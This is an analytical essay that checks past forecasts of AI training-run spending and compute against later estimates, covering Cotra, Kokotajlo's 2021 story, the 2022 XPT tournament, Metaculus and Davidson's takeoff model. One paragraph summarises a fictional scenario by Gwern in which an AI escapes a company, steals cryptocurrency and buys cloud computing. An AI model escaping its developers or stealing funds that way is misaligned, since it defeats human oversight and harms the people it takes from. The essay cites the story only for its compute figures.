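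Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives an improvement of about 9.4 times, which matches the revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that Hadshar reports for 2025.

Cotra's revised figure was too high for actual training runs. To match it at 50 percent utilisation, a developer would have to rent an H100 for about 47 cents an hour, but the going rate has been $1.50 to $3.00. Grok 4's training run got 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is 2.5 times Cotra's first figure but just over a quarter of her revised one. Hadshar, using Epoch AI's hardware data, concluded in 2023 that price-performance had already overtaken even the revised figure. Those data probably understate the cost of a training run, which also includes networking and time when the chips are idle.

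At the revised price, a billion-dollar run in 2025 would have used 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times as much as Grok 4. Even the conservative $300 million would have bought 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice as much as Grok 4 used. Cotra had good reasons for each change to the price, but her original figures for spending and price together gave a much better forecast of compute.

### The score for whole compute bills

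Developers' total spending on compute passed $1 billion before the cost of any single training run did. If OpenAI's compute spending was already tripling each year, it passed $1 billion in 2023, and Anthropic's did so in 2024.

Cotra's $1 billion was a forecast of the cost of one training run, and it was probably too high. She was not forecasting a company's total spending on compute, which in 2025 was 16 times that figure at OpenAI and about 7 times at Anthropic.

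Cotra put the cost of a whole project at 2 to 10 times that of its final training run, so a billion-dollar run implies a project costing $2 billion to $10 billion, which is a fairer figure to compare with OpenAI's spending. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, near the top of that range even before adding salaries and data. The match is loose because a year's research covers more than one project, but the upper part of her range describes OpenAI well, and the company's actual ratio in 2024 was also about 10.

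The forecast looks weakest on growth after 2025. It expected spending to double every two years, or grow 41 percent a year, but OpenAI's compute bill has roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's has roughly quadrupled. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that the capital some frontier companies receive has also been tripling every year.

If a training run costs $1.4 billion in 2026, the whole project would cost $2.8 billion to $14 billion by Cotra's ratio. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. If half goes to research, as in 2025, research compute would cost $25 billion, nearly twice the top of that range.

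The sums Cotra thought a company could raise by about 2040 have also come within reach much sooner. The largest companies can already find hundreds of billions of dollars in a year. Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026, for example, is about $220 billion. This doesn't confirm her figure for 2040, because she meant spending on a single project and Amazon's total pays for much besides AI.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a $1.4 billion training run, which is less than 3 percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 700 million H100-hours, which Amazon's New Carlisle campus could supply in about six weeks. If OpenAI spent the same share of its compute budget on one run as it spent on GPT-4.5 in 2024, that run would cost about $2.8 billion, twice Cotra's figure. The public evidence for 2026 is compatible with either amount.

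If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would overtake Cotra's curve around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By mid-2030 it would be about $39 billion, compared with less than $7 billion on her curve, which doesn't reach $39 billion until about 2035.

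## Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story of the years to 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast in the form of a story. It describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026, including the size and cost of the largest models, the supply of chips and the money coming in.

The story was close on the largest training runs. In it, the leading model of 2023 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, much like Google's Gemini Ultra, and nobody trains a substantially larger model in 2024. The story was wrong about chip supply, and it gave no figure for the investment boom it predicted for 2026.

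### Where the figures came from

Kokotajlo wrote the story in chronological order, without choosing an ending first. He imagined 2022, then took that year as given and imagined 2023, and so on. He didn't expect every detail to come true, and he sometimes kept an implausible one because he couldn't think of anything better.

Kokotajlo took the trends in his story largely from Cotra's 2020 model. He told Collier for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had looked at work such as Cotra's, seen how fast models were growing, and extended the trend. In a note in the story's 2025 chapter, he wrote that he expected compute prices and algorithms to improve about 50 percent faster than she had forecast, and willingness to spend to be "a bit less".

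Cotra's figures imply roughly the same amount of training compute as the story. She expected a training run to cost $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. Steady growth between the two gives about $280 million at the end of 2023. Her forecast implies about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for that year, so this would buy 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In the story, companies keep paying because revenue in 2023 is high enough to repay training costs "within a year or so". Most of the new apps don't work yet, but enough do to keep venture capital flowing. Hardware stops the growth. The largest training run takes a whole year and a significant fraction of the chips Nvidia and others produce, so companies find it hard to go any bigger.

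Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra mainly about what compute could achieve, rather than how much of it anyone would buy. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo 2021), published five months before the story, he imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster, so that a project like GPT-3 could use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. He described five things researchers might build with ideas from 2020, such as a text, audio and video model with 10¹⁷ parameters, or a simulated world in which intelligence evolves. He gave a 90 percent chance that the speedup would lead to transformative AI within five years, while Cotra's estimates implied about 50 percent.

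Kokotajlo calculated that someone who thought the chance was 80 percent should expect transformative AI around 2040, ten years earlier than Cotra did. He called his other objections to her report minor. In a later comment on the story, he recalled that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029 when he wrote it. He expected slightly smaller budgets than Cotra but advanced AI about two decades earlier.

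### The claims and the record

| Year | Claim in the story | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The largest models are similar in size to GPT-3 | Google's PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute; OpenAI finished training GPT-4 | Too low |
| 2022 | The chatbot market, about $2 billion in 2021, grows faster than 30 percent a year | OpenAI's revenue alone was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Almost certainly right |
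| 2023 | The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars | At rental prices, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra | Somewhat high |
| 2023 | A run takes a whole year | 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 | Wrong |
| 2023 | A run uses a significant fraction of chip output | About 25,000 chips for GPT-4 | Too vague |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs in about a year | True of GPT-4's final run, but not of OpenAI's research budget | Right for one run |
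| 2024 | The largest run is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ for models released by then; more for GPT-4.5, released in 2025 | Exact by release date |
| 2024 | The chip shortage starts to ease | It got worse | Wrong |
| 2025 | Willingness to spend is a bit below Cotra's forecast of $1 billion | $490 million for Grok 4 | Right |
| 2025 | Compute is ten times cheaper than in 2020 | About six times cheaper | Roughly right |
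| 2025 | Better methods cut the compute needed to train a giant model tenfold | Probably over 200-fold | Far too low |
| 2026 | There is a new chip shortage, and capital pours in | Chip rental prices rose; capex reached record levels | Right direction, no figures |

The story also has models of half a trillion parameters in 2023 and "trillions" in 2025. OpenAI and Google haven't published parameter counts for their largest models of those years, so these claims are hard to check. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to spending. Half a trillion parameters is only about three times GPT-3's size, but 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 160 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so to use that much compute, the story's model would have to learn from about 55 times as much data as GPT-3.

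### A year of training, and who pays for it

Rental prices are the fairest basis for scoring the cost of the 2023 model, because Kokotajlo started from Cotra's forecast and she used rental prices. "Hundreds of millions" implies at least $200 million. At rental prices, Gemini Ultra cost just under that and GPT-4 cost well under half of it. The amortised costs are much lower, at $30 million for Gemini Ultra and $40 million for GPT-4.

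The error for GPT-4 comes from the length of the training run. Renting its 25,000 chips for a year at the same price would have cost about $300 million, but OpenAI needed them for only about three months. But the story's cost and compute figures are consistent with each other, since 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $195 million at GPT-4's rental cost per FLOP.

Collier counts the claim about cost as correct, but restates it as "$100 million-plus". Nardo (2026) does the same in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, listing revenue covering "$100M+ training runs" among the story's successes. The restated claim is easier to meet than the original, and GPT-4 meets it only if the cost of its whole development counts, not just the final run.

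The claim about revenue is right by a wide margin if "training costs" means one final run. Collier puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $2 billion at the end of 2023, about 25 times the rental cost of training GPT-4. But OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. In spring 2026 its annualised revenue was about $25 billion, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), half of what it planned to spend on compute that year. A company could therefore easily cover the cost of each training run from product revenue and still need outside money for the research behind the next one.

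### Was there a bigger model in 2024?

The graders disagree most clearly about 2024. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, scored 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. Spicer spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer named three claims as the most impressive: that revenue would repay training costs, that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Collier's interview a year later, Kokotajlo agreed that companies had trained bigger models in 2024 and that the story was wrong on this point.

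Both verdicts are defensible, because Spicer's fits the models released by the end of 2024 and Kokotajlo's fits the models in training. Gemini Ultra, from 2023, had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the best-known releases of 2024 were no larger. GPT-4o used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a reader of Spicer's post gave 3 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2. (Spicer had at first compared the forecast with a model more than ten times smaller.)

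But OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. The training run used an estimated 185 million H100-hours, or about 1.6–2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 25 to 40 percent utilisation. That is three to five times the story's figure. Spicer published the grading a few days before OpenAI released the model.

The story's figure is for the most compute "spent on a single training run", so judging it by the training date is the stricter test. The figure was too low by that test, but it was still a good forecast, far closer than Brockman's prediction that the 2018 trend would last five years.

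Harder predictions earn extra credit on Spicer's scale, and the compute figure probably deserves less of it than the prediction of a pause. Anyone could have got close to 5 × 10²⁵ using Cotra's published numbers, but her forecast had spending rising every year, so it didn't point to a pause. The two claims also overlap, because the story's 2024 figure is based on the assumption that nobody has trained anything much bigger since 2023.

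In the story, companies spent 2024 "fine-tuning and distilling and playing around with their models" (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). This describes quite well where the money went, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and much of the rest paid for experiments. But Kokotajlo gave no hint that this other work would cost one company billions of dollars a year.

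### Chips

In the story, the chip shortage begins to ease in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Spicer lists this among the worst predictions. By Spicer's count, seven fabs opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier adds that many planned fabs ran late and that the shortage worsened, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

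Kokotajlo accepted that he had probably overestimated how quickly companies could build fabs, though he thought his predictions were too imprecise to show by how much. He rejected the broader criticism that he expected everything physical to happen too fast, pointing out that the story predicted no self-driving cars.

In the story, the United States and China are in a full-scale fight over chips in 2024, with export controls and tariffs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents Kokotajlo's later scenario, says of the 2021 story, "He got it all right", but lists exceptions, including that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before it does in the story.

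### Where the numbers stop

The story's last figure for training compute is in the 2024 chapter. Its last dollar figures are in the 2025 chapter, where a model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 costs $10 million. Cheaper compute and better training methods each account for a tenfold reduction.

The tenfold fall in compute prices is close to what Kokotajlo's changes to Cotra's forecast imply. At her long-run rate, FLOP per dollar rises fourfold in five years. With progress 50 percent faster, it rises eightfold. It actually rose about sixfold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Judging by Grok 4, Kokotajlo changed both her price and spending forecasts in the right direction.

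Kokotajlo expected much too little progress in algorithms. His story has them improve tenfold in five years, or about 1.6× a year, while an Epoch AI estimate cited by Astral Codex Ten is 3× a year, or more than 240-fold over five years. That gain and the sixfold improvement in price-performance would together cut the cost of the billion-dollar model to about $700,000. Estimates of algorithmic progress are rough, but the story's figure would be too small even if the true rate were much lower than 3×.

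The story is compatible with the largest training run of 2025 costing anything from about $40 million to slightly less than $1 billion. The higher amount, at ten times the FLOP per dollar DeepMind got for AlphaStar, would buy about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used. But in the story "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and companies prefer to let models run for longer before they answer. So they might only have repeated a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $40 million at 2025 prices.

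The shift away from size was a good prediction, although xAI trained a larger model. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that no leading company had completed a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but stressed that outsiders knew little. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost only about a quarter more than GPT-4.5.

The story gives no investment amounts for 2026. In it, AI assistants provide "all sorts of lucrative services", the stock market is "going crazy", and investors put in large amounts of capital while the industry builds a "bewildering" number of fabs. There is also a new chip shortage. In reality, AI companies were short of compute that year and the price of renting it rose, but the earlier shortage had never ended.

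Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected their capital expenditure in 2026 to be more than five times its level in 2021, when Kokotajlo wrote the story. The story's phrase "capital is pouring in" could have meant a doubling or a tenfold rise, so Kokotajlo deserves credit for predicting a boom but not its scale. The story also emphasises fabs, while these companies spent most of their money on data centers and the equipment inside them.

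### Gwern's undated takeover

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) also gives figures for compute and cost, but it is set in "20XX", so its figures can't be checked against a particular year. In the story, an AI escapes from a technology company, steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and spends $50 million an hour on cloud computing. At that rate, it would take about ten hours to spend what Grok 4's training run cost. Developers in the story must report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4's training run used more than four times that much compute.

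In Branwen's text, which he has revised since 2022, the compute of the largest runs also doubles about every 18 months, because they use a constant share of the world's growing supply. This rate would have been far too slow as a forecast for the 2020s. Compute for frontier language models has doubled about every five months since 2020, largely because developers kept spending more on each run.

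## The 2022 forecasting tournament: 35 million dollars for the largest run of 2024

Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars by the mid-2020s. In 2022, a much larger group of forecasters gave a median forecast of only $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024. OpenAI probably spent more than ten times that on training GPT-4.5 in 2024.

The forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 89 were experts on subjects related to existential risk, such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's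 forecasts.

### The question and the answers

The organisers asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if there was no authoritative source. Each participant gave a median and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered, and even fewer experts did. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, gives between 14 and 19 experts for this question and one on algorithms, including five to seven AI specialists. The "expert" forecast therefore comes mostly from people who worked in other fields.

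For 2024, the typical superforecaster gave a 90 percent range of $10 million to $70 million, which left about a 5 percent chance of a run costing more than $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million. The experts had started well above the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts during the discussion, which moved them further from the right answer, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. On threats to humanity, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

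The longer-range forecasts were lower still relative to what happened. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median doubling time from 2024 to 2050 as 8.4 years, which implies:

*$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million in 2050*

GPT-4.5 passed that amount in 2024, by the central estimate of its rental cost. Grok 4 passed it in 2025 by both the rental and the amortised method. The superforecasters' range for 2050 works out to about $50 million to $1 billion, and the largest run of 2026 may already have cost more than $1 billion. The tournament's report counts forecasts for 2030 of under $110 million as low.

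| Source | Cost of the largest run | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | 6–11 percent, 2024–2050 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | $60 million by the end of 2024 | 6–20 percent, 2024–2050 |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | about 41 percent, 2025–2040 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, 2023 | $60 million in 2023 | 34–91 percent |
| Public evidence | about $390 million in 2024; $490 million in 2025 | about 140 percent, 2016–2023 |

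The Direct Approach model estimates when transformative AI will arrive by extrapolating scaling laws. Its range for spending growth doesn't overlap with the tournament's ranges. The difference in growth rates greatly affects estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050.

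In 2023 Hadshar thought it was too early to tell whether the tournament or Cotra would be closer on the cost of the largest run. Cotra was closer, with a figure for 2025 that was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low by a factor of 11.

### GPT-4 had already finished training

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October. The question covered every experiment up to the end of 2024, so the answer was already at least the cost of GPT-4 when forecasting ended. The amortised cost of $40 million is somewhat above the superforecasters' median, and the rental cost of $78 million is above the top of their range.

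The forecasters could not have looked up GPT-4's cost, because OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and the cost estimates came later. One team wrote in its rationale that GPT-4 would probably "not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a DeepMind language model from earlier in 2022. That was reasonable for an outsider to believe at the time.

But outsiders had evidence that much bigger runs were affordable and likely. Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, and $35 million is 7 percent of that. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser published a guess of about $200 million for GPT-4. In February, Sevilla and colleagues reported that training compute was doubling about every six months.

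Some teams estimated that Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, cost around $10 million to train. If compute grows 4× a year and FLOP per dollar improves about 1.38× a year, the cost of the largest run grows about 2.9× a year. Starting from PaLM, this gives about $180 million by the end of 2024, without using any knowledge of GPT-4. That is five times the superforecasters' median, but still less than half the estimated cost of GPT-4.5.

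Some of the teams had also read the report in which Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased runs were two to eight times as big as the published ones. Hadshar found that the forecasters did not cite this as a reason for higher forecasts. She could not tell whether they disagreed with it, had overlooked it or had misunderstood the rules. The tournament's report lists, as an argument for *lower* forecasts, the possibility that the most expensive experiments would stay secret. This makes sense only if secret experiments don't count, but under the rules they did. Multiplying $35 million by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, which would have been a much better forecast.

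### A modest multiple of the current cost

The low and high forecasts came from different methods. One team wrote that the lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". The higher ones followed Cotra's method of estimating what companies could afford, or what a megaproject costs as a share of GDP, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards that level.

The first method depends on knowing the present cost. Going from $10 million to $35 million is a multiplier of 3.5. Applying that multiplier to GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million gives about $270 million for 2024, fairly close to the $390 million for GPT-4.5. This reconstruction is rough, because not every team started from exactly $10 million, but it suggests that most of the error for 2024 came from an out-of-date starting point and that the multiplier was only a little too small.

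The same excuse does not apply to the forecasts for later years. The superforecasters expected the cost of the largest run to grow rapidly at first, from $10 million to $35 million in a little over two years, and then by about 9 percent a year for a quarter of a century. Even if they had forecast 2024 correctly, that later growth rate would have put the largest run of 2025 at about $420 million and the largest run of 2030 at less than $700 million.

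Forecasting from budgets also has a weakness, because companies may not spend all they can afford. Carey's $20 billion ceiling shows how large the gap between the two can be. But budgets are useful for ruling out forecasts. Microsoft had already given one small company several times the forecast amount, so that amount was unlikely to be near the limit of what a company could spend.

The forecasters did better on prices. As Hadshar converts their answers, the superforecasters expected a dollar to buy about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024, which is close to what the estimates for GPT-4.5 imply (roughly 4–7 × 10¹⁷). This was partly luck. The question was about the retail price of chips, not the cost of a training run, and one team complained that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article. Multiplying the two median forecasts gives:

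*$35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, the forecasts implied that the largest training run up to the end of 2024 would be barely bigger than GPT-4's.

### The teams' reasons

The most common-sense argument was that costs had stopped rising. One team wrote that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years" and put DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, in the same range as PaLM. Another noted that the 2018 trend implied an experiment costing $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Growth had indeed stalled since DeepMind's unusually large game-playing systems of 2017, but costs rose about threefold a year over the longer period that Epoch AI later studied.

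Several forecasters argued that the trend in training costs could not last. The team that cited AI Impacts on this point used the same numbers as Carey. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. This is a good argument against a $200 billion training run, but it doesn't help predict whether the largest run will cost $35 million or $350 million, because both are tiny fractions of those budgets. By 2022, growth had already slowed to a rate that companies could keep up for years.

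Another team saw "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google. The hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure did fall slightly in 2023, but they also moved money towards AI. The $35 million forecast was only about 0.02 percent of their 2022 capital expenditure, so even after severe cuts they could have afforded a training run several times as expensive.

The argument about data came from DeepMind's Chinchilla research. One team took it to mean that developers would not have enough text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and concluded that models would get smaller and use less compute. That conclusion is weak, because a developer can train a smaller model on more text and still use more compute. A forecaster on another team pointed out that video and other kinds of data had more room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly says that finding enough data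 for the runs expected by 2030 may be difficult, but that synthetic data and data other than text should make it possible.

Some teams thought cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models would offset the cost of larger models. One therefore expected spending to level off, and perhaps fall, after 2030. So far, developers have used the savings to train bigger models and have also raised their budgets.

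Another argument was that experiments lasting more than a few months seemed unwise, which might limit how much anyone could spend on one. Training runs have stayed fairly short, but developers can spend more by using more chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on about 8,100 H100s costs $35 million, and OpenAI used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5.

One forecaster suspected that researchers had done the recent spending to show off, and that companies would soon decide it wasn't worth the money. The revenue from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed, gave companies a much better reason to keep spending.

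The best argument for low spending was about modular systems. One team thought total spending on AI training might rise a good deal while each experiment stayed small, because developers would build separate parts and coordinate them. Most research spending did go to work other than final training runs, though for a different reason. But the team was wrong, at least for the 2020s, to think that individual runs would therefore stay cheap.

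Forecasters who expected more spending cited competition between rich companies and more investment as AI created more value, reasons that now look ordinary. Even they had fairly small amounts in mind. The team that made the point about value gave a median forecast of $25 million for 2024, and was explaining why the answer might be higher. Others mentioned an international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or an economic explosion driven by AI, but neither was needed to reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

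### How the tournament scored overall

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for four questions about AI capabilities, and both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated progress on all four. Three questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

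The published results do not cover spending. The institute says the 38 questions included "other AI progress indicators" but does not name them in its summary, so it is unclear whether the institute scored the 2024 spending forecast.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

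Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend. The institute cautions that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Spending on training runs, however, was changing quickly. Assuming no change would have given an even worse forecast of it than the superforecasters' answer, while extending the trend would have given a much better one.

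### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' forecasts, has had questions on the cost and compute of the largest training runs. Its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened in June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4, and had 25 forecasters. Their median for the first year it covers was $128 million, with the middle half of the probability between $60 million and $214 million. The median was 28 percent below the result, which was $178 million.

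These forecasts were far more accurate than the tournament's, but they were also easier to make, because users had seen GPT-4 by then and could keep updating their forecasts after the question opened. The $178 million is also closer to the rental cost of Gemini Ultra, $191 million, than to what OpenAI was spending on GPT-4.5. Even compared with $178 million, the superforecasters' $35 million would be five times too low.

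For the later years, Metaculus users gave medians of $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The last figure is hard to interpret because the question's scale seems to stop at $1 billion, although the question runs to the end of 2030. The question's writer apparently did not expect forecasts above that amount.

An older question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), opened in January 2021. A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For one early date, the median of 43 forecasters was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Metaculus recorded a result of 13,500, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. This forecast was slightly too high. The date was probably before April 2022, since PaLM used about twice as much compute as the recorded result. (Metaculus later displayed a result of 321,000 beside the same forecast. This looks like a mix-up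 with a later date, because the accuracy scores did not change.)

For the last date, probably the end of 2030, the Metaculus median is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the middle half of the probability runs from 6 × 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹. Grok 4 came close to the bottom of that range in July 2025. *AI in 2030* extends current trends to models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest existing ones, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the starting point is Grok 4. If FLOP per dollar keeps improving 1.38× a year, a run at the Metaculus median would cost about $1 billion at the end of 2030. A developer may already have spent that much on a single run in 2026.

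## Forecasts made as the spending began: Davidson, Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

In Cotra's model and the 2022 tournament, spending rose along a fixed curve regardless of what AI could do. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, built a model in which investment speeds up once AI can do a noticeable share of the world's work. Open Philanthropy published the model in January 2023, and its best-guess version put that point at around 2034.

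The boom began about ten years earlier than Davidson expected. He also expected the extra money to make the largest training run grow faster, but most of it went elsewhere. Later forecasters could already see the boom. Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and *AI 2027* in 2025 were much closer about the machines companies would have, but they too expected larger training runs than anyone is known to have completed.

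### How the model links money to results

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. Like Cotra, he assumed that enough compute would produce the required system. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP and 20 percent automation would take 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much.

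The simulation repeats a loop in small steps of time:

1. Multiply spending on the largest run by FLOP per dollar and by the quality of the algorithms, which gives the run's effective compute.
2. Work out what share of tasks AI can automate with that much effective compute, and with the chips available to run it.
3. If the share has reached 6 percent, switch investment to its faster growth rates.
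4. Calculate how far research, some of it now done by AI, has improved chips and algorithms, and how much the economy and the budget have grown. Then start again.

Davidson calls the switch in step 3 "wake-up", the moment when governments, technology companies and armed forces grasp what AI could be worth. Davidson put world GDP at about $100 trillion, with about half going to labour, so automating 6 percent of that work, the threshold for wake-up, would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably use it for that task within a year of trying, even if none has done so.

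Once AI does part of the research, better AI speeds up work on chips and algorithms, which improves the next model. Better AI also makes the economy grow faster, and the training budget grows with it. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback shortens the time from 20 percent to full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

### Growth before and after wake-up

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives continuous growth rates, which the table converts into yearly multiples.

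| Spending on | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training run | 2.1× a year until 2030, then as fast as world spending on compute | 2.6× a year at first, later 1.25× | about 1 percent of world GDP |
| Compute worldwide | about 1.2× a year | 1.25× a year | 10 percent of world GDP |
| Hardware research | 1.04× a year | 1.19× a year | 1 to 3 percent of world GDP |
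| Software research | 1.22× a year | 1.28× a year | none given |

Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to rise 400-fold, from about $10 million for Google's PaLM in 2022 to about $4 billion in 2030. Spending would then grow at the pace of the chip industry until wake-up, a few years later, started another period of rapid growth.

That burst comes almost entirely from putting a larger share of the world's computing power into a single training run. Davidson thought one run could use at most about 10 percent of the world's computing power in a year, for example 30 percent of it for four months. In 2022 the largest published run was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than that. After wake-up, developers would quickly close the remaining gap, and then the budget could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. In the most extreme version, one buyer makes a deal with Nvidia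 or the chip manufacturer TSMC for most of a year's output and trains a model 100 times larger than any before it.

The report gives two inconsistent rates for this concentration, with the share of chips used for the largest run tripling each year in one place and doubling in another. The 2.6× in the table uses the slower rate, and the faster one would give about 3.7×.

To estimate how fast the chip supply itself could grow, Davidson looked at industries that had expanded quickly. TSMC's revenue had grown at 14 to 29 percent a year, and countries in the Second World War had mostly raised munitions output at 20 to 45 percent a year. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, which suggested annual growth of 14 to 35 percent. He settled on 22 percent and would have been surprised by anything above 40. He described these estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical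 data".

Davidson estimated that each doubling of total spending on hardware research had led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. A developer about to spend $1 trillion on one training run would therefore do well to spend $500 billion on hardware research first, if that doubled FLOP per dollar. But so much has already been spent on this research that faster growth in yearly spending takes more than ten years to have its full effect.

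The ceiling of about 1 percent of world GDP, or $1 trillion, is four times Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP. It seldom matters, because the simulations usually reach full automation before spending gets that high.

The web version of Davidson's model gave about 2040 for full automation. The published summary also gives 2044 for a best-guess run and 2043 as the median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The gap between 2044 and 2040 probably comes from an optional feature that lets a smaller model make up for its size by running longer. Davidson found that this feature brought the best-guess date forward by about five years. He attributed only about two years of the difference from Cotra's dates to faster growth in spending, and about six to AI's help with research and economic growth.

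### Was 2023 to 2026 the wake-up?

In Davidson's simulation, wake-up begins at the 6 percent threshold, but in the text he thought investors would probably react much earlier, once impressive demonstrations made AI's potential obvious.

The second description fits well. ChatGPT appeared shortly before the report, and GPT-4 shortly after. The capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta dipped in 2023 but was growing by about 70 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. Davidson expected investment to rise after wake-up from tens of billions of dollars a year, its level when he wrote, to trillions. By 2026 worldwide spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion, compared with the roughly $550 billion a year that the whole semiconductor industry earned at the time of his report.

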